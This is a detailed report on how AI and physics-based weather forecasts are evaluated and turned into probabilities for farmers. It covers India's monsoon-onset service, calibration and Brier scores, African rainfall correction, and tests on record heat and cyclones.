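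The researchers therefore guarantee only that no farmer loses on average, and only if the forecast is calibrated and contains everything the farmer believes the forecaster has already taken into account. A farmer gains only if the forecast contains information that is new to them and matters to a decision they have to make. Aitken and colleagues used these conditions to decide what to release in India. Beyond a week ahead, the AI models alone did not meet these conditions, so farmers received the blended forecast instead.

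A field trial run in a single season can give a misleading estimate of a forecast's value. In the worked example, a 30% chance of a false onset leads dryland farmers to wait, which saves an average of 200 rupees an acre. In a one-season trial, farmers with the forecast would end up 1,000 rupees an acre worse off than those without it if the rains held, and 3,000 rupees an acre better off if the rains failed. Enrolling more farmers in the same season would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true average, because they would all have had the same weather. Only results pooled over many seasons and regions can approach that average.

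Higher income doesn't always mean that a farmer is better off. Aitken and colleagues prove this with the example of a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, and whose utility is the square root of income. With insurance, the farmer ends up with 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Drought comes one year in ten, so the insurance isn't worth buying, and without it the farmer's average income is 90 and average utility is 9. If a forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of it in the other 20%, the farmer buys insurance only in the risky years. Average income falls slightly, to 89.7, but average utility rises to 9.3, so a researcher who measured only income would wrongly conclude that the forecast had harmed the farmer.

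The team instead counts changed decisions. If a farmer understands a sound forecast and acts differently because of it, the new choice must be better by the farmer's own standards. So at least as many farmers benefit as change a decision. Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on much besides the farmer's choices.

This shortcut is valid only after someone has established that the forecast's probabilities are calibrated. The dryland farmer who receives a forecast of 10% when the true rate is 30% also changes a decision, sowing instead of waiting, and loses 200 rupees on average. Counting changed decisions would treat that loss as a benefit.

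### Where the assumptions are weak

The theory also assumes that farmers read the number correctly, but experiments show that people misread probabilities in several ways. In the worked example, a dryland farmer who treats anything under 50% as "it won't happen" pays an average of 750 rupees instead of 700, the same as with the warning issued above 50%. An irrigated farmer who waits at any mention of risk pays 1,000 rupees, which is 400 more than with no forecast.

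A forecast also has value only if the farmer is free to act on it. The model can account for some constraints, such as debt and lack of credit, which raise the cost of a failed sowing. Ganesh Bhalekar, the tenant farmer who in 2017 ruled out sowing a second time, stood to lose a season rather than a bag of seed, so a very small chance of failure should have been enough to make him wait. But even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to a farmer who must sow on the day the hired tractor comes, because that farmer has only one option.

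Aitken and colleagues also assume that one farmer's decision doesn't affect another's income. That is reasonable for a single village but less so for a message sent to 38 million people. If a forecast leads farmers across much of a state to sow the same crop in the same week, seed and labour may cost more and the harvest may sell for less.

The basic model also assumes that the farmer decides only once, but India's service issued a new forecast every week. Waiting is safer and also gives the farmer better information, so it can be worthwhile even when the risk is below the threshold. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss model to this choice. Whether to wait depends on how much a user gains by deciding early, how quickly the forecasts improve and how much they tend to change.

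### The case for "wait a week"

Given these difficulties, a service might do better to send plain advice. In the worked example, the chance is 10% or 70% three-quarters of the time, and the two farmers should then make the same choice, so the number adds nothing to "sow" or "wait". Over all seasons, one of the farmers loses only 50 or 100 rupees an acre by getting a yes-or-no message instead of the probability. If misreading is common, that loss may be worth accepting for a message that nobody misunderstands.

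But the adviser has to choose the cut-off, which means guessing the farmers' costs and how they will react to false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates both problems. It puts the villagers' cost of running to the hill at $60 and the loss from a wolf attack at $600, so the boy should have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance was above 10%. Many of those cries would have been false alarms, and the villagers would have stopped coming. The paper then models people who comply less as false alarms increase. In its simplest version, where protection is cheap, the best cut-off for a warning rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. The 58% isn't a recommendation, because the paper assumes how compliance falls rather than measuring it. Its stronger point is that anyone who issues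 a yes-or-no forecast has made both guesses, whether they realise it or not, while a forecaster who issues probabilities doesn't have to.

A service could also give the advice as a condition that farmers check against their own costs. At a 30% chance of a false onset, the rule "act when the probability exceeds C/L" becomes "wait if a failed sowing would cost you more than about three times what waiting would". The dryland farmer, for whom a failed sowing costs four times as much as waiting, would wait. The irrigated farmer, for whom it costs twice as much, would sow. The ministry would not need to know which farmers have pumps. Only trials with farmers can show whether they would find this easier to use than "30%". Aitken and colleagues drew partly on focus groups with farmers when they worded the 2025 messages.

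## Tests against past seasons: can the probabilities be believed?

Researchers check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated by running it on dates from past years and comparing its forecasts with what rain gauges, satellites or thermometers recorded.

### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

Suppose a model issues 100 forecasts of whether the rains will start in the coming week. Fifty gave a 10% chance, and the rains started within the week in 5 of those cases. The other fifty gave an 80% chance, and the rains started within the week in 25. A reliability diagram plots the share of cases in which the event happened against the forecast probability for each group. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, as the 10% group does. The 80% group lies far below it, at 50%, so the model is overconfident.

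The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the rains start and 0.64 if they don't. The table compares the model with climatology, which gives 30% every week because the rains started in 30 of the 100 cases, and with a corrected version of the model that gives 50% wherever the original gave 80%.

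| Forecast | First fifty weeks | Other fifty weeks | Brier score | Improvement on climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 80% | 0.215 | −2% |
| Climatology | 30% | 30% | 0.210 | 0 |
| Corrected model | 10% | 50% | 0.170 | 19% |

The model separates risky weeks from safe ones, but it scores slightly worse than climatology because it is overconfident. Correcting one number makes its forecasts useful. The last column shows the Brier skill score, which depends on the baseline as much as on the model.

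Calibration alone isn't enough either, because climatology is perfectly calibrated in this example but doesn't distinguish one week from another. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a random case where the event happened had a higher forecast probability than a random case where it didn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The correction in the table doesn't change the AUC, because 50% still ranks above 10%.

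### Seven models on the Indian monsoon

Masiwal and colleagues tested how well six AI models and IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, predicted the date of local monsoon onset. The AI models were AIFS, GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and two Chinese models, FuXi and the longer-range FuXi-S2S. The researchers used forecasts started twice a week from early May until the rains came. Many earlier tests started a model shortly before a known event, so it had little chance to raise a false alarm. The main results cover the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India that the researchers divided into ten squares about 400 km wide.

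The tests simplified the definition of onset to the first wet spell after 2 June, the median date the monsoon reaches Kerala, whether or not a dry spell follows. The date cutoff removes about 74% of false onsets, but the rest count as real. *Predicting Dry Spells of the West African Monsoon Season* (2025) warns of the same risk in definitions without a dry-spell condition.

In 2019–2024, most models' onset dates for the next 15 days were about two days closer to the actual onset than the historical average date. The models also missed fewer onsets, but raised false alarms about as often. At 16–30 days, most models did no better than the average date, though IFS and GenCast kept some skill to about three weeks. GraphCast did worst at this longer range. It was the only model with larger errors and more false alarms than the baseline in every period tested. Blurring alone can't explain that,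 because AIFS was also deterministic in this test and did better. In some seasons, FuXi never predicted an onset.

The researchers also computed probabilities from the four models that produce ensembles. For the next 15 days, IFS, GenCast and NeuralGCM all beat climatology on the Brier score, on the AUC and on a related score that penalises near misses less. Over the full 30 days, only IFS and NeuralGCM had positive Brier skill, but IFS had a lower AUC than climatology. In the reliability diagram for the first 15 days, most points lie below the diagonal, which means the ensembles were overconfident.

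### A baseline that updates as the season passes

Masiwal and colleagues scored the models against the fixed historical record. This makes the models look better than they are late in the season, because the record does not account for the rains not having come yet.

Aitken and colleagues built a baseline that updates on each forecast date. They replaced each past onset date at a location with a small bell curve and added the curves to get a smooth distribution. They then discarded the part before the forecast date and scaled up the rest to total 100%, which is how the 9% for the area near 18°N became 42%.

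The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears better or worse than the baseline. Suppose the 42% is right and a model always gives 30% in that situation. Its average Brier score is 0.258, against 0.353 for the fixed climatological record and 0.244 for the updated one. The model is therefore 27% better than the fixed record but 6% worse than the updated one, which a farmer could work out by seeing that the field is dry and remembering past seasons.

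The updating baseline outperformed the fixed record at every lead time from one to four weeks, and it also outperformed NeuralGCM's raw probabilities. Even after the researchers corrected NeuralGCM's overconfidence, the baseline was better on some measures at longer lead times. These results are why the team judged raw AI forecasts unfit to send beyond one week. Masiwal and colleagues found skill at about 20 days, which is compatible with this result because they measured skill against the fixed record and used a definition of onset that ignores later dry spells.

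### How the blended forecast works

Aitken and colleagues combined the updating baseline with AIFS and NeuralGCM in a multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chances of several exclusive outcomes. The outcomes are onset in week 1, 2, 3 or 4, or later. For each week k, the model has the form

log(P_k ÷ P_later) = constant + sum of (weight × input)

where P_k is the chance that the rains start in week k, and the five chances must add up to 100%. Each of the four weeks supplies nine inputs. Three are the updated baseline's chance of onset and how far the wettest five days in each AI forecast exceed or fall short of a typical wet spell. Four more are products of these three, which stop the regression from counting the same evidence twice when the sources agree. The last two are the rainfall in the driest ten days of each AI forecast, which helps to identify dry spells.

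The regression learns its weights from past seasons. If AI forecasts of a wet spell four weeks ahead have rarely come true, they get little weight and the probabilities depend mostly on the baseline. The regression does not use the disagreement among ensemble members, because the researchers gave it only the average rainfall of NeuralGCM's 30 members, and AIFS produced a single forecast. The probabilities sent to farmers therefore reflect how often similar predictions had been right before and how likely onset was at that date. This corrects overconfidence, but it may miss a year when the atmosphere is unusually hard to predict.

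The regression estimates 144 weights from 25 seasons and 32 squares, so it could easily fit quirks of those years. To guard against this, the researchers left out each year from 2000 to 2024 in turn, fitted the weights on the others and scored the forecasts for the year left out.

In the first week, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than the updating baseline's and 25% better than the fixed record's. The gain shrank with lead time but remained positive up to four weeks ahead. In a separate test on 1965–1978, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks. The blended probabilities were well calibrated in both periods. In 2000–2024, the blend also beat every fixed-weight average of its three sources, even when the researchers chose the weights with hindsight. In 1965–1978, however, the best such average did slightly better on one measure.

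The approach may also suit countries with shorter records than India's. Training the baseline on fewer years made it worse but only slightly worsened the blend, probably because the AI forecasts contain some of the same information.

### The 2025 season

The 2025 forecasts are the cleanest test, because the team archived them publicly as it made them. The monsoon was also unusual that year. It reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. Both AI models' raw forecasts, started on 20 May, already showed the pause.

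Masiwal and colleagues found that, over the season, AIFS's onset dates for the next 15 days were wrong by 2.3 days on average and NeuralGCM's by 2.5, compared with 6 for climatology. At 16–30 days, AIFS's error was 6.8 days, worse than climatology's 6, while NeuralGCM's was 4.9. NeuralGCM's probabilities over the full 30 days were barely better than climatology on the Brier score and slightly worse on the other two measures.

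The blended forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than the fixed record's, but this overstates the blend's skill because the fixed record was a poor predictor in such an unusual year. Aitken and colleagues report that the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, which is reassuring, and that it also beat the updating baseline.

Some forecasts came after the rains had started, and the researchers reasonably left them out of the scores. By the agricultural definition, the rains started in seven squares before any message went out, and five other squares received a forecast one to three days after onset. The service kept sending forecasts until the Meteorological Department had declared that the monsoon had reached half of a square, and the department's criteria differ from the agricultural ones. Farmers who received a late forecast were told to expect rains that had already started.

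### Predicting a false onset

A farmer looking at wet soil in June most needs to know how likely a dry spell is to follow. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested the same seven models on this question at lead times up to 30 days. Some models produce too much light rain, which hides dry spells, so the researchers set each model's thresholds separately to make its wet and dry spells about as common as real ones. They used the historical chance of a false onset, calculated from 124 years of gauge records, as the baseline.

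In the core monsoon zone, the ensembles kept some skill at every lead time. Single yes-or-no forecasts did well up to about 10 days ahead and less well after that. The models that did best on well-known past false onsets reproduced their cause, a burst of monsoon-like winds that soon collapses. The results are in a conference abstract that gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

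The ensembles were again overconfident at high probabilities. In the earlier worked example, if the forecast were 60% but the true rate were 40%, the irrigated farmer would wait, at a cost of 1,000 rupees an acre, although sowing would have cost 800 on average.

### African rainfall before and after correction

In the tropics, correcting forecasts can matter more than the choice of weather model. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compared raw and corrected forecasts over a year. Averaged over the region, IFS's raw forecasts of daily rain were worse than climatology beyond a lead time of two to three days. FuXi, GraphCast and GenCast also performed poorly without correction, because they were trained on rain data from ERA5, which represents tropical rain badly.

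One of the corrections, isotonic distributional regression, estimates probabilities from what happened after similar forecasts in the past. If a model forecast 10 mm on 100 past days and 60 of them stayed dry, a new forecast of 10 mm becomes a 60% chance of no rain, with the remaining 40% spread over the amounts that fell on the other days. The only assumption is that a higher forecast never makes heavy rain less likely. The method produces probabilities even from the forecasts of a deterministic model such as GraphCast. Adding the ensemble's spread as an input made little difference for IFS.

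After correction, IFS, FuXi and GraphCast all beat climatology out to seven days, with similar scores. IFS also did so when corrected by a small neural network that meteorologists in the region now use every day. The network produces 1,000 ensemble members for a week's forecast in under 30 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, but it underestimates the chance of very heavy rain.

Corrected GraphCast had the best average score for the region by a small margin. But its advantage came largely from the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan, and the corrected physics-based forecast did better in the densely populated highlands of Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda. *SAFE* (2025) makes the general point that a spatial average doesn't show whether a model can be trusted in a particular place.

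Nath, Sow and colleagues (*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, 2026) extended the comparison to the whole continent. They applied the same correction to GraphCast, GenCast, FGN (the design behind WeatherNext 2) and IFS, fitting it on some years and testing it on others. Where GraphCast and FGN differed significantly from IFS, the median improvement was about 5%. In eastern and southern Africa it reached 7–10% outside the June–September season. Above 2,000 metres the AI models had no clear advantage over IFS, probably because their grids are too coarse to represent mountain rain. Corrected GraphCast scored about as well as FGN overall, but FGN was better at longer lead times.

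All the models did worst from June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa. IFS was no better than climatology by days five to seven. The AI models lost their advantage at about day seven when measured against two of the three rainfall datasets, but not against the third. A West African farmer deciding whether to sow may therefore get only about a week of useful warning, even from a well-corrected forecast of daily rain.

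These datasets are estimates that combine satellite images with readings from a sparse network of gauges, and their values differ. When checked against one of them, CHIRPS, all four models did worse than climatology in dry areas, possibly because CHIRPS itself is unreliable there. Neither African study checked its forecasts against individual gauges.

### Temperature at weather stations

Researchers can check temperature forecasts against thermometer readings. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models against readings from more than 10,000 stations for 2025, a year that none of the models had trained on. A strong score against ERA5 did not guarantee a strong score at the stations. Part of the gap comes from ERA5 itself, whose temperatures typically differed from the thermometer readings by 2.1°C, and by more in hilly country. A model that matched ERA5 perfectly would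 have the same error. The stations are also unevenly spread, so a global average is least informative about places with few of them.

Poorer countries may gain less from AI forecasts for other reasons too. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) describes a comparison in which AIFS improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecast more in wealthy, densely populated regions than elsewhere.

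National weather services already have tools for local correction. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology corrected AIFS forecasts with the system it uses for physics-based forecasts, without changing any settings. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025) reports that the accuracy of both probabilities and single values improved about as much as it does for physics-based models. Blending AIFS with the physics-based forecasts helped even where AIFS was not the most accurate model.

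### One onset a year

Each location has only one onset per season, so the ten squares that Masiwal and colleagues studied had at most 60 onsets between 2019 and 2024. Neighbouring squares often share an early or late year, so there are fewer than 60 independent cases. Forecasts issued twice a week add many points to the diagram, but they are repeated predictions of the same onsets. Even if a perfectly calibrated model gave a 30% forecast in 60 independent cases, the observed frequency could fall anywhere from about 18% to 42% by chance. The researchers concluded that they could not rank the models definitively.

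Testing on more years means including years the models were trained on. AIFS was trained on 1979–2022 and NeuralGCM on 2001–2018, so most of the 2000–2024 test period overlaps with the training data of at least one of them. Masiwal and colleagues found no sign that the models did better in their training years. Testing on 1965–1978 avoids the overlap, but those forecasts start from poorer estimates of the atmosphere, made before weather satellites were in regular use. The researchers also used those years to choose AIFS and NeuralGCM, which may make both look slightly better than they are. The only test season without these problems is 2025.

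### From a 200 km square to a field

The blended forecast's probabilities refer to the average of the gauges in each 200 km square. India's gridded record uses 1,380 gauges, about one for every 2,400 square kilometres. A field can differ from the average in either direction, and the probability for a field is generally less certain than the probability for its square.

A forecast that is calibrated for a grid square can be overconfident for a single field within it. Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance that the rains start in the square this week, 30% next week and 10% the week after. Suppose also that half the fields get their rains in the same week as the square, a quarter a week earlier and a quarter a week later. The chance that the rains start at a particular field this week is then 37.5% (half of 60% plus a quarter of 30%), and the chance that they started there last week is 15%.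 A farmer who knows that they didn't start last week can raise the 37.5% to about 44%, which is still well below the forecast's 60%.

Averaging also hides dry spells. If storms hit different parts of a square on different days, the average may show steady rain while some fields go ten days without any. The chance of a false onset is therefore likely to be higher for a field than for the square around it.

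The Indian team reduced the problem by not sending forecasts to areas where onset dates vary most within a square. Aitken and colleagues suggest finer squares and daily forecasts as improvements. Finer squares would help only if each had enough gauges to show when its rains start.

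## Tests on rare and record-breaking weather

The weather that damages farms most is rare in any test period, so a model can score well over several ordinary seasons and still fail in a record heatwave or flood. Researchers have tested for this failure by retraining a model on data without the strongest storms, scoring forecasts of weather that broke local records, and evaluating forecasts over whole cyclone seasons. Their results partly conflict, mainly because the studies used different scoring methods, and some tested single forecasts while others tested ensembles.

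### Why a model may fail beyond its records

Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, usually on its records from 1979 onwards. A model trained on data up to 2017 has only 39 Junes for any one place. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in those 39 years. A physics-based model doesn't need an example of the event, because its equations apply at 48°C as they do at 40°C. A neural network has learned only what tended to follow past conditions, and its training doesn't determine what it does when conditions are more extreme than any of those. It may continue the pattern correctly, or it may forecast a value close to the most extreme in its training data.

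An ensemble may not reveal the problem, because its members all share what the network learned. If the training data contain no storm that strengthens past a certain point, every member's storm may stop strengthening near that point, and the members will then agree closely on a wrong answer. Training fits the ensemble's spread to the model's errors on familiar weather, so the spread can be right on ordinary days but much too small in unprecedented weather.

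### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from Nvidia that takes fairly little computing to train. From its 1979–2015 training data they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. Because it also removed a quarter of the data, the researchers trained other copies, as a control, on an equally small set that kept the strong storms.

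The researchers trained five copies of the model on each training set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Copies trained with strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they made the cyclones somewhat too weak. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the copies trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using those copies would have expected a Category 3 storm and seen no sign in the ensemble that this might be wrong.

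The researchers had shrunk the differences between starting conditions to a tenth of ECMWF's, which probably narrowed the spread. But the five separately trained copies also made the same error. This matters for WeatherNext 2, which also relies on separately trained networks, because separate training can't reveal an error caused by a gap in their shared training data.

Average scores didn't reveal the gap either, because the copies trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on everyday weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. The experiment covers one older model and one hazard. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness, but they didn't test any.

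### Learning from storms in other regions

The same experiment also produced encouraging results for copies of the model trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These copies still predicted that strong cyclones there would intensify, though usually less well than copies trained on everything. In the western Pacific, they did about as well for 3 of the 13 storms tested. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones, even though both kinds of storm have equally low pressures. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing moisture.

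In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi predicted about 25 mm. To find out how GraphCast predicted so much rain, the researchers trained it further on altered records in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 mm. The new version still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rain forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, so the original version had relied on heavier storms elsewhere.

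Learning from storms in other regions could help farmers in countries with short rainfall records, provided that a similar storm has happened somewhere in the world. Even then, models tend to forecast too little rain in the heaviest storms. For five of the heaviest comparable storms of 2020–2023, which brought 90–100 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30–60 mm. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, so part of the cause is probably that training on squared error blurs forecasts.

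The Dubai result also makes the forecasts look more accurate than a farmer would find them, because the 60 mm comes from ERA5, which also supplied the training data. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that gauges measured 144 mm at Dubai Airport and as much as 259.5 mm elsewhere in the Emirates within 24 hours. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the event gives no reason to prefer either kind of model.

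### Record heat, cold and wind

The most prominent result against AI models comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever a grid square was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. On land in 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, with three AI models: GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather.

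The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time, with its largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record. The AI models also predicted too few records. Results for 2018 were similar.

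Earlier case studies had mixed results. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) examined GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. Zhang and colleagues summarised the findings in a conference talk, saying that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

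Part of Zhang and colleagues' result comes from selecting cases in which a record was broken. A forecaster who knows that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C might forecast the average, 40°C. If the record is 41°C, that forecast will be 2°C too low every time the record is broken, even though the average is correct. Scoring only the record days would favour a forecaster who says 42°C every day. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared missed records with false alarms, where HRES again did better. But they checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, its estimate of the actual weather.

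In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same reference for every model. The table gives their results for forecasts one to ten days ahead in 2022, including those from Microsoft's AI model Aurora. False alarms are given as the share of a model's forecast records that did not happen.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat false alarms | Cold records missed | Cold false alarms |
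|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% |

By the cost-loss reasoning, a vegetable grower who can cheaply cover seedlings against cold would prefer HRES, while one whose protection is expensive may prefer Aurora. Biegert and colleagues also found that the models had about the same amount of information about extremes, and that the differences came mostly from calibration, which a service can try to correct.

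An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), applied the same statistical correction to each model and then compared their forecasts of extremes, including rain. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. The researchers fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, so the results show what an ideal correction could achieve.

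### Ensembles on record weather

Farmers need ensemble forecasts, which comparisons of single forecasts leave out. In October 2026, two groups published tests of AI ensembles on the record-breaking weather of 2022. Both found that the AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast up to five days ahead in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better, respectively, than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext 2's probabilities added up to about the number of records that occurred, while the physics-based ensemble's total was about a third too low.

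The researchers then counted how often a record was hotter than every member of the ensemble had predicted. This happened for 39–45% of records with the physics-based ensemble, 11–21% with GenCast and 9–17% with WeatherNext 2. At 5,778 weather stations, the shares rose to 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50–52% for the AI models. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some cases picked for being extreme. A grid square's average temperature also differs from a single station's, but conditions on a farm are more like those at a station, so a service that doesn't correct for local conditions should expect similar misses.

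*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, with the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles' scores for record heat were 18–34% better two days ahead and 2–10% better ten days ahead. Their scores were also better for record cold, while results for wind varied by model.

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from cases in which no record fell. It gave less probability to records that didn't happen, which is useful to anyone harmed by false alarms, but it was hardly better at predicting the records that did. By contrast, when temperatures fell more than two standard deviations below the old cold record, its error was about half the physics-based ensemble's.

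The two groups disagree about whether the physics-based ensemble's probabilities of record heat are too low or too high. Wessel and colleagues found them too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues found them about eight times too high two days ahead for heat far beyond the old record, but that estimate rests on only 28 cases, several of which may belong to the same heatwave. The groups also used different grids and references. Wessel and colleagues checked forecasts against ECMWF's analysis, which contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases were in both. The evidence therefore supports the ranking of the ensembles on record heat more strongly than any particular probability of a record.

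These results are consistent with the experiment with the missing cyclones. A record for April in Punjab may be an ordinary temperature in the Sahara, so an AI model may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. The 2022 tests show that AI ensembles can forecast heat that is new to a place, but not whether they can forecast heat that appears nowhere in the training set.

### The 2025 and 2026 cyclone seasons

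Google DeepMind's cyclone model has done very well on new storms. In 2025, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 165 nautical miles, against about 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that its errors were also lower than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The model was ahead again in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) estimates that the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

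The 2025 Atlantic season included three Category 5 hurricanes, so its storms weren't easy to forecast. But the season didn't test forecasts of unprecedented weather, because many Category 5 storms were already on record. The results also don't apply to every AI model. ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but predicted strength no better than a simple baseline. Local 10 attributes this largely to the coarse ERA5 data, which lead the model to weaken hurricanes too quickly.

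Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar difference between forecasts of a storm's position and its strength. Among 41 storms from 2025, the design behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for position than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did so in 78%. Both AI models underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare even when the storm is. Unusual paths are harder to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but not on sudden turns.

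### Too weak, or too unlikely

A forecast can mislead a farmer by making an extreme event too weak or by giving it too low a probability. Suppose a rice grower will harvest early if the forecast chance of more than 100 mm of rain is above 20%, and the true chance is 30%. In one ensemble, 15 of the 50 members predict the storm in the district, but with 70 mm of rain instead of 120 mm. In another, only 5 members predict the storm, but with the right amount of rain. The first ensemble gives a 0% chance of more than 100 mm and the second gives 10%, so the farmer leaves the crop standing in both cases.

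The two errors need different corrections. If 70 mm in the first model has usually meant about 120 mm in reality, a service can correct the amount and recover the 30% chance. Chalumeau and colleagues did something similar when they compared where each model placed its own strongest winds, regardless of speed. The AI models placed them better than the physics-based ensemble did. In the second case, making the storms stronger doesn't help because most ensemble members have no storm. The service has to learn from many past forecasts that a 10% chance in this model corresponds to an actual chance of 30%.

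Both corrections depend on past cases, so they are weakest for weather with no precedent. The isotonic correction for African rainfall, for example, assigns zero probability to any amount larger than those in the years it was fitted to, even if some ensemble members predict one. Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble with a bell curve, which has no such limit. That reduced the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often.

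### Which farm hazards the tests cover

Moderate weather at the wrong time often damages crops, so tests on record-breaking weather cover only some of the hazards farmers face. The table pairs each hazard with the most similar of these tests.

| Hazard | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | Record cold two metres above the ground (Zhang and colleagues; Van Velthoven and colleagues) | Colder air at crop height, and frosts that damage a crop without breaking a record |
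| Heat at flowering | Unusual and record heat for the month (Wessel and colleagues) | Several hot days in a row during a crop's flowering period |
| Flood | Heavy rain in Dubai and five other storms (Sun and colleagues) | Ensemble probabilities, river levels and water standing in fields |
| Long dry spell | False monsoon onsets up to 30 days ahead (Gupta and colleagues) | Dry spells longer than any in the records |

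Tests cover temperature best. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat above the 90th percentile, a level that is hot for the month but not record-breaking, was 23% better than the physics-based ensemble's. This score is closer to what a wheat or rice grower needs to know at flowering than a score for record heat. The improvements for record heat were generally smallest over Africa and the southern mid-latitudes.

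Rain has been tested least, although it matters most for sowing. Zhang and colleagues left it out, as GraphCast's developers had, and Wessel and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI models can forecast rain more extreme than any in the historical record. Both ensemble studies scored forecasts for single points in time, so they don't show whether a model gives the right chance of ten dry days in a row or five hot ones.

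### When the weather is outside the record

A service can compare its AI forecast with a physics-based ensemble. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model, and Engelke, one of the researchers, told KIT (2026) that for the most extreme events physics-based models "remain indispensable". This argument is weaker for heat, because the physics-based ensemble did worse on heat in the ensemble results. The comparison is still useful, since the two kinds of model can fail for different reasons. Comparing the forecast with a second AI model is less reassuring, because Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to make errors on the same events.

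Some weather centres, including ECMWF, already run both kinds, but India's 2025 onset blend contained no fully physics-based forecast.

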